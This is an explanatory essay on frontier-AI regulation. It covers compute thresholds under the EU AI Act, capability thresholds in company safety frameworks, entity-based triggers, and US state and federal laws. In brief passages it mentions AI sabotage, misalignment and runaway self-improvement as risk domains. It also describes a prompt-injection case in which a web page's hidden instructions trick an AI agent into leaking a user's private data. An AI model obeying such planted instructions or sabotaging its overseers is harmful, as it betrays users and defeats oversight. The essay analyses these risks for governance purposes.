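Under Article 52, a provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their compute in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate it before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission then if the estimate is above 10^25. The notice has to give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the company reached it. A company whose estimate falls short, like the 9 × 10^24 in the example, has to keep counting compute through post-training and after release.

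The provider can argue in the same notice that its model does not belong in the stricter tier. Birch Film, the imaginary video generator from the hospital example, was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies to it. Its provider would have to show, using actual or forecast benchmark results, that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. The provider is also advised to include details such as the model's design, its training data and the tools it will probably use. The burden of proof is on the provider and becomes harder to meet the further the model's compute is above the threshold. Before refusing, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply.

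Birch must comply with the stricter rules while it waits. If the Commission agrees with Birch, the duties end on the day the Commission informs the company, but Birch must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially. The Commission will not accept the argument that a model is safe because the company has added safeguards. It holds that such a model still poses the risk, and it counts the safeguards towards the provider's duty to reduce that risk.

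The option to rebut the presumption makes the EU threshold work somewhat like the filter that Heim and Koessler describe, and they welcomed it. But the main way to rebut the presumption is to show that a model is less advanced than the best models, which doesn't rule out dangerous capabilities. A model two years behind the best might still be able to break into a hospital network.

### Designation and the public list

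The Commission can also designate a model for the stricter tier even when its training took less than 10^25 FLOP. It may do so after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Recital 111, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes these individual decisions as a complement to the threshold, for models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above it.

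Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria the Commission has to consider when deciding whether to designate a model. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, the first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The others include the model's capabilities and reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A widely used model can therefore be considered for designation even if it was fairly cheap to train.

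The Commission can also designate a model, and fine its provider, if the provider should have notified it and did not. The stricter duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, so the provider gains nothing from the delay. When the Commission relies on Annex XIII, the duties apply only from the day it informs the provider. A provider's request for reassessment must give new reasons, and a provider that loses has to wait six months before asking again.

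The public list that Article 52 requires would give everyone else some of the certainty of a rule that names models. But *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission's public account of the system as enforcement began in August 2026, mentions no designated model. It says that providers must notify the Commission, and that the Commission's AI Office had been receiving information and holding compliance talks with providers since the previous year.

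Outsiders have had to work out for themselves which models the tier covers. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) treats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol as posing systemic risk because they are large, leading models, and does not cite an official classification. Developers can apply the threshold without a list because they know how much compute they used, but a hospital that buys one of these models usually cannot.

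### Hooker's objection

In 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known critique of these thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Her central claim, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing." A threshold written into law is therefore likely to miss the models it was meant to cover.

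A model can become more capable without crossing a training-compute threshold. A developer can let it reason at length before answering, or have it produce many answers and choose the best, both of which use compute only when the model runs. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, can give the small model similar abilities for much less compute. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability across the whole industry.

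Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, adds the concern that thresholds aimed at future dangers could draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening. The company suggests improving compute thresholds rather than abandoning them, by letting them change over time, using other criteria alongside them, and clarifying the rules for counting FLOP.

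Heim and Koessler agree with much of this, and they cite Hooker when they call compute a crude proxy. But they argue that Hooker's essay pays too little attention to what the thresholds are for. If a company that crosses one only has to notify the government and test its model, a mistake leads to some unnecessary paperwork and testing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the same point about registration. It argues that registration gives the government a much better view of the leading models, and that the main harm is that some companies fill in forms unnecessarily. It adds that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until agencies can evaluate models well themselves.

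This reply is convincing for models that a threshold covers needlessly, as long as the duties stay light. But in the EU, providers in the stricter tier must reduce systemic risks and secure their models, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Heim and Koessler hoped that the Act's codes of practice would tie the safeguards to test results. Hooker's objection matters more when a law imposes heavier duties based on compute alone.

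### Dangerous models below the threshold

The argument that a threshold is only a first filter is much weaker for models that the threshold misses. If the threshold catches a harmless model like Birch Film, a later test can correct the mistake, but a dangerous model that it misses gets no later test. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these models to other laws, and they doubted that post-training could raise a small model to the level of one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, which would give regulators time to respond.

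They wrote this just before companies began to sell models that reason at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more compute when a model runs might make one below the threshold as powerful as those above it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. But counting inference toward the threshold would not be a simple fix, because one customer might run a model for a second and another for a week. Whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how people use it as well as on how the developer trained it.

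The EU guidelines leave a gap between the models in the stricter tier and the models that providers must report. A general-purpose model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the world's best is in the stricter tier by law, because the legal test is capability. But under the European Commission's interpretation, its provider doesn't have to notify anyone, because only the compute thresholds trigger that duty until the Commission adopts other measures. The Commission could designate the model, but it would first have to find out what the model can do.

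Cedar Probe, the start-up's hacking model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP, is even harder to designate. If fine-tuning has left it good only at hacking, it is not a general-purpose model, and the Commission can't use this designation power. If it has kept its general abilities, the Commission could consider it under Annex XIII, but its training compute wouldn't bring it to the Commission's attention, so somebody would have to test it.

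## The case for measured-capability thresholds

A rule based on a hacking test would cover Cedar Probe, which is far below the EU's 10^25 threshold, but not Birch Film, which is above it. Supporters of capability thresholds start from cases like these. They argue that if a government fears AI will help someone hack a hospital or spread a disease, its rule should cover the models that can give that help, whoever made them and however much compute their training took.

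Tests also detect improvements that a count of training operations misses, such as gains from longer reasoning or better tools. Their results can help a company choose safeguards, too. If a test shows that a model can coach a novice through laboratory work on a virus, the company knows which questions to block. It couldn't learn this from the fact that the model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

AI companies have written the most detailed capability thresholds themselves, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. A framework describes dangerous levels of ability and the protections the company plans to have in place when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with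 such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### From a threat scenario to a threshold

All three of the earliest frameworks have a threshold for help with biological weapons. Writing such a threshold begins with a threat scenario, which describes how an attack might happen and what stops most people from carrying it out. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives lack of laboratory skill as an example of such a barrier. A novice can read about a pathogen but may fail in the laboratory because nobody is there to explain what went wrong. A model that could explain it would remove that barrier.

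OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for the abilities the company tracks most closely. Each must have a plausible path to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be immediate or irreversible and not possible in the same way with the tools of 2021.

The developer then turns the scenario into a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. A model meets OpenAI's equivalent threshold, called High, if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance"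 in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

Because OpenAI compares each model with a fixed 2021 baseline, small increases in help add up across releases. If it compared each model with the one before it, every release might add only a little help and none would ever cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a similar baseline, a world without generative AI.

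None of the three companies says in its threshold how much help is "significant" or "meaningful," so people can disagree about whether a model has reached it. A compute threshold avoids this problem because it is an exact number, but its connection to harm is much looser than a capability threshold's.

### Testing and the early-warning margin

Developers usually start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones if the cheap ones don't settle the question. The Frontier Model Forum describes three methods. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one the company already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, testing can stop. A bottleneck assessment checks for an ability that experts think attackers lack, such as guiding novices through laboratory protocols. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps of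 an attack, some with the model and some without, and researchers measure how much the model improves their success rate.

The tests have to show what a determined attacker could get out of the model, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available, and recommends also fine-tuning it if the company plans to release the weights. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people may later find better ways to use it.

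A model can also cross a threshold between tests. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. Suppose that a score of 80 percent on a laboratory test corresponds to the critical level, and that models gain up to 15 points between assessments. The alert threshold then has to be 65 percent or lower. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

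Nobody knows how wide the margin should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that its tests should give a warning if scaling a model up sixfold could bring it to the threshold. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support it. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) also admits that, while the rule was in force, it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.

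### Decisions and safeguards

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as test results. At OpenAI, staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. It then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

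At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed the risks adequately and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind writes only that "the appropriate governance function" decides. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

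A model that can help novices with biological weapons needs two kinds of protection. Deployment safeguards stop customers from misusing it. Anthropic's include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and rewards for people who report ways around them. Security safeguards stop thieves from copying the weights, because someone with the weights can remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

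The threat scenario also determines how much security a company needs. Google DeepMind uses a scale from the research organization RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. For its biological threshold, DeepMind recommends a little more than level 2, with measures such as background checks and a team that looks for insider threats. It reasons that the people who would gain the most from the model's help have few resources, so they are unlikely to manage a sophisticated theft.

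### The three frameworks compared

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
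| Threshold for help to less skilled or poorly resourced attackers | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Critical: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Threshold for help to experts | Can replace scarce world-class specialists in developing a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or does the full engineering or synthesis without human intervention | None |
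| Duties at the lower threshold | Maintain or improve on current safeguards, known as ASL-3 | Security controls, plus misuse safeguards before outside release | Recommended security level 2+, plus a safety case before outside release |
| Duties at the higher threshold | Apply equally strong safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | Halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | None |
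| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different things. Google DeepMind's critical level for biological weapons is close to OpenAI's High level, while OpenAI's Critical level is much more dangerous. Google DeepMind also has a lower "tracked" level, which it added in April 2026 for models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm. A law that required safeguards for "critical" models without defining the word would bind the two companies at very different levels of capability.

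The companies' thresholds also cover different domains. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model would not cross one just because it could break into a hospital's network. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

All three companies may take their competitors into account. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protections. It must first confirm the release, judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides how much risk a release would add. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must approve any decision that depends heavily on such comparisons. Because the baselines are fixed, competitors'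 models do not affect whether a model crosses a threshold, but they can still affect the safeguards that follow.

### Unable to rule it out

A test can leave a company unsure which side of a threshold its model is on. Suppose Alder, the imaginary vendor, asks 40 novices to attempt a safe imitation of some laboratory steps. Of the 20 who can use Alder One, five succeed, compared with two of the 20 who have only the internet. The model seems to have raised the success rate from 10 to 25 percent. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −8 to +38 percentage points. If Alder counts a 20-point increase as significant help, the trial hasn't shown whether the model is above or below that threshold.

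Whether Alder can release Alder One without extra safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. It can if the rule applies only to models with a proven dangerous ability. If the rule applies unless Alder shows that the model is below the threshold, Alder must add the safeguards or run a better trial.

Developers have increasingly adopted the more cautious approach. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. A model close to a threshold needed the stronger safeguards even if nobody had shown that it had crossed it.

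OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had reached that level.

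This approach protects the public when tests are inconclusive, but it becomes more demanding as models improve. A weak model fails easy tests, which is good evidence that it can't do anything harder. Once a model passes every easy test, the company needs harder and slower ones to show that it still lacks some important ability. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

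Under a capability threshold, a harmless model may end up with expensive safeguards because nobody can prove that it is harmless. Compute thresholds produce the same kind of over-inclusion, but capability thresholds should affect fewer harmless models, since only models that already do well on the relevant tests are hard to prove harmless.

### Developers can rewrite their own thresholds

A company that writes its own framework can also change it. OpenAI has completed one revision since 2023, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each made several. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development if a model was about to reach the next level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, replaced this with separate lists of what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what it thinks the whole industry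 should do. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or strong evidence that all of them have strong safety measures, though it remains free to pause in other cases.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on leading models.

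Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. In October 2024 it decided that an early ability to replicate and adapt without human help would trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards. It has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times. Under the July 2026 wording, a model that speeds up research does not cross this threshold if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic says this is because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The distinction is sensible, but the company drew it after admitting that it was becoming hard to show its models fell below an earlier version of the threshold, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the change clarified the threshold or weakened it.

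OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 because it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics, partly because outsiders cannot fully study nuclear weapons without classified information. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the rules for that level were unfinished. OpenAI announced the next revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August 2026, eleven days after finding that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. In late September it was still working on a framework for the safety documentation it wants before large training runs.

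Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a threshold nobody may revise is also dangerous. Companies wrote the early versions before they had seen the abilities the thresholds describe, and some of their guesses were poor. Some revisions have also tightened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's tracked levels brought less capable models into its framework, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish lists of their changes, so critics can compare the versions.

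This is a good reason to allow revision, but not to let the company control it. Anthropic's explanation for version 3.0 supports legislation, because a developer has less reason to fear that its rivals will skip a safeguard if the same law binds them all.

### How laws make the frameworks binding

Recent laws build on the companies' frameworks instead of replacing them with thresholds written by legislators. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

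SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, which thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the framework. The developer may change its thresholds, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

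In the EU, the same duty comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a provider a recognized way to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for models in the stricter tier. Signatories must write a safety and security framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, carry it out and review it at least once a year. In the framework, they define tiers for each major risk, normally by what a model can do, and state which safeguards they expect to need at each tier. A provider that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can fine providers that don't comply.

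The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore included a section on harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the Californian and European requirements. The company had dropped a closely related subject from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

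Gaps remain between what companies promise and what regulators can enforce. OpenAI now has two documents, and it says one of them, the Preparedness Framework, includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic calls its policy voluntary and deals with California's SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may therefore not be enforceable under SB 53. The law also doesn't set a minimum for the thresholds, so a company can comply by choosing weak ones and following them. The AI Office has more power here, because it can decide that a provider's framework is inadequate under the AI Act.

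### The incentive not to look

If Alder has to buy expensive safeguards only after a test shows that Alder One can help make a weapon, its cheapest option is to skip the test. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law triggered by dangerous model properties would create "quite perverse incentives", giving developers a reason not to investigate their models or disclose what they find. They add that the damage could be serious because the public relies on these companies for most of what it knows about the risks.

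Ball and Ramakrishnan also think it is too early to write such properties into law. Researchers disagree about which behaviors are dangerous and how to measure them, and a dangerous ability is likely to emerge during training, when it is hardest to assess. Ball and Ramakrishnan see answering these questions as a main purpose of regulation, so they think a law that applied only once they were answered would come too late.

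One reply is to use a different trigger for the duty to test, as the EU and California do. In the EU, the provider of a model above the compute threshold must evaluate it whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The results affect only which safeguards the provider needs. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is much weaker against this arrangement, and they accept that some requirements within a broader regime might depend on model properties.

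The burden of proof also affects how companies test. If a company must add safeguards unless it can show that a model is below the threshold, it can't avoid them by skipping the test, but it has a reason to run a weak one. A model tested with poor tools can score as low as one that lacks the ability. Weak testing can also be unintentional. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

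Companies can reduce the temptation by keeping the people who test models separate from those who build them, as the Frontier Model Forum suggests. Outsiders have trouble checking whether companies do this. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

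None of this applies to Cedar, the start-up with the hacking model. Cedar has no framework and no duty to test. A capability threshold would cover Cedar Probe in practice only if the law also required small developers to test their models, or gave a public body the money and access to test the models for them.

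## The case for covering large developers

If a bad test result brings a company under a rule, the company has a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan would remove that reason by covering every company that spends enough on developing advanced AI, whatever its models can do. They call this entity-based regulation. Like SB 53, it names no company. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science office. He now works at OpenAI, which such a rule would cover, as *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes.

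### Companies change more slowly than models

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of a rule tied to models is SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because its supporters expected the successors to GPT-4 to come from much larger training runs. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models largely because it reasoned at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Google, DeepSeek and others soon adopted the same approach. A rule based on OpenAI's spending would have covered o1-mini without an amendment.

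Duties that apply to each "new" model are also hard to define, because developers constantly fine-tune their models, combine them and connect them to other software. Requiring a full safety report after every small change would make little sense, but a looser definition of "new" might miss a change that matters. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal avoids having to decide where one model ends and the next begins. A covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the models it is training, storing or using, and between those dates if it made a decision likely to add a lot of capability or risk.

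The claim that companies change slowly is more convincing about which companies lead the industry than about how much they spend. The same few companies could lead for years while spending across the industry rises so fast that a fixed dollar threshold covers dozens of others. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers may have to change the threshold, but expect them to do so less often than with a compute threshold. They also think legislators with no technical training can follow corporate spending more easily than training methods.

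### Risks outside any single model

Many AI products now combine several models. A company can split a hard task among dozens of small models that work in parallel, each far below a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a powerful agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but was trained on some dangerous data. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could use information from the weaker model.

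This argument is stronger against compute thresholds than against capability thresholds. A company can test the two models together to find out what the pair can do, but it can't learn that by counting training operations.

Some risks don't depend on what a model can do. A foreign government might steal a secret training method from a careless company and use it to build its own powerful models. A badly vetted employee might sabotage the systems that keep the company's work safe, or executives might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent theft and sabotage. Testing Alder One would not reveal that any of this had happened at Alder.

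These examples are a strong argument for giving companies duties that go beyond their models, but a weaker one for a spending trigger, because a law can use a model to decide whom it covers and then regulate the whole company. For example, a law could require any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to vet its staff and protect its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this approach a sensible intermediate step, though they point out that it keeps some drawbacks of a model-based trigger.

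### Banks and drugs

American law already regulates some industries mainly by company and others mainly by product. Many rules for banks depend on the bank's size, whereas a drug company needs approval for each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the difference makes sense. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

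Supporters of covering large developers compare them to banks. A model that hundreds of millions of people use constantly faces new attacks, such as a web page with hidden instructions that trick an AI agent into revealing a user's private data. The developer has to keep watching for these attacks and fixing the weaknesses, so its conduct after release matters as much as the model's abilities at release.

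The comparison with banks fits models that run on the developer's own servers. Models with open weights are more like drugs. Once Alder has published a model's weights, it can't monitor or repair the copies, and supervising Alder more closely afterwards would do little about them. The model's capabilities at release therefore matter a great deal, and a capability threshold is meant to measure them.

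### A billion dollars a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending counts only if it goes towards models that learn from large and varied data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. Because planned spending counts, a rich new company could come under the rule before it had built its first model. Ball and Ramakrishnan present the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

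Cedar, the start-up whose fine-tuned model can break into a hospital's network, would spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider small developers like this a more serious objection than corporate trickery. They argue that a rule for the biggest developers would still be necessary, because those developers would pose distinctive risks even if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller ones. A second rule might cover the smaller developers if their number were manageable. If there were too many, governments could restrict who may use or possess powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, or they could pay to make hospitals and power grids harder to attack. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate the remaining risks.

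Fir, an imaginary phone maker, spends $1.2 billion a year on a general assistant that is still two years behind the best. The sample trigger covers Fir even though its assistant adds little risk. (It would not cover Birch, the video company, at any level of spending, because a video generator isn't meant for a wide range of intellectual tasks.) How much it matters that Fir is covered depends on the duties, which Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open. The options they describe range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power plants face. Resident inspectors would be hard to justify at Fir, but the company can easily afford to publish a yearly safety report, and if its assistant catches up, the government will already know something about the company.

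### Three state laws

SB 1047 would have required developers to plan for harms such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to take reasonable care to prevent them. Critics objected that cheaper computing would gradually push ordinary models past the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations, so an amendment limited the bill to models whose training compute also cost at least $100 million. California's 2025 bill, SB 53, kept the compute threshold but replaced the model's training cost with the developer's revenue.

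New York and Illinois have since adopted nearly the same trigger. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, measured a developer's size by its spending on compute, but later amendments replaced this with California's revenue test. Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

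All three use "frontier developer" for a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold, counting its affiliates.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Main duties of every frontier developer | Main extra duties of large ones | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in the previous year | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
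| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same | Same | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments; yearly outside audit; registration | 1 January 2027, but 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

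The outside audit is Illinois's main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). All three laws otherwise rely mostly on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends disclosure as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ball and Ramakrishnan reason similarly.

None of the three laws would cover Alder One, even though the assistant can break into a hospital's network. Alder One's training took 3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but less than a third of the American one.

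### What the developer owes and what each model triggers

Suppose that Alder has revenue of $4 billion a year and trains a successor, Alder Two, with 2 × 10^26 operations. It is now a large frontier developer. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, some of its duties continue whether or not it releases anything:

- It must publish and follow a safety framework for all its frontier models, and review the framework at least once a year.
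- An outside auditor, in which Alder has no financial interest, must check each year whether it complied. Alder then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit.
- It must normally send the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models.
- It must register with the state and, if it is privately held, list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it.
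- Its employees must have an anonymous way to raise safety concerns inside the company.

Other duties apply to each model. When Alder releases Alder Two, it must publish a report giving the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Because Alder is large, the report must also summarize its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played in them. As in California, a substantially modified version of Alder Two needs another report, so it is still difficult to decide what counts as a new model.

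A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has the basic reporting duties and must not retaliate against whistleblowers. But only large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a smaller company that skips its required model report does not risk those fines.

The company-wide duties also cover only part of what worried Ball and Ramakrishnan. Alder must explain in its framework how it stops insiders and outsiders from altering or taking unreleased model weights. But the law doesn't mention secret training methods, so a company could fully comply while leaving its most valuable algorithm poorly guarded.

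The definition is also unclear about companies that adapt other companies' models. The compute total includes "the original training run" as well as any fine-tuning that the developer applies to an earlier model. Suppose that Alibaba trained a Qwen model with more than 10^26 operations, and Airbnb fine-tuned it to answer guests. On one reading, Alibaba's training run counts toward Airbnb's total, so Airbnb has trained a frontier model and, given its revenue, needs a safety framework and a yearly audit. On another, Airbnb counts only its own operations and is far below the threshold. The second reading fits the law's purpose better, since Airbnb is not developing AI at the frontier.

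### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering a bill that would replace much of these state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026, which Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares with the state laws. The draft defined large developers as those with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced in July, instead uses a test based mainly on spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend.

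The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold and sorts the developers above it into three tiers. A developer is "large" if, together with its affiliates, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. It is "very large" if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because spending is counted over three years, a company that spends $350 million a year can count as large, although that is about a third of what Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger requires.

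Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A large developer would also need a federal registration, a safety framework and a yearly outside audit of whether it had followed that framework. A very large developer would have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, with a report at least every six months. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which would partly close the gap in SB 53 that allows weak thresholds.

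Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defended the spending test in a statement released by Rep. Jay Obernolte. He said it would limit the bill to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and leave start-ups free to develop new technology. But the lowest tier has no spending test, so the basic reporting duties would apply to frontier developers of any size, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out.

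The bill would use compute and money to decide which developers to oversee, but one of its powers depends on the danger a particular model poses. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding, and the developer could challenge the order in court.

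The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the bill targets.

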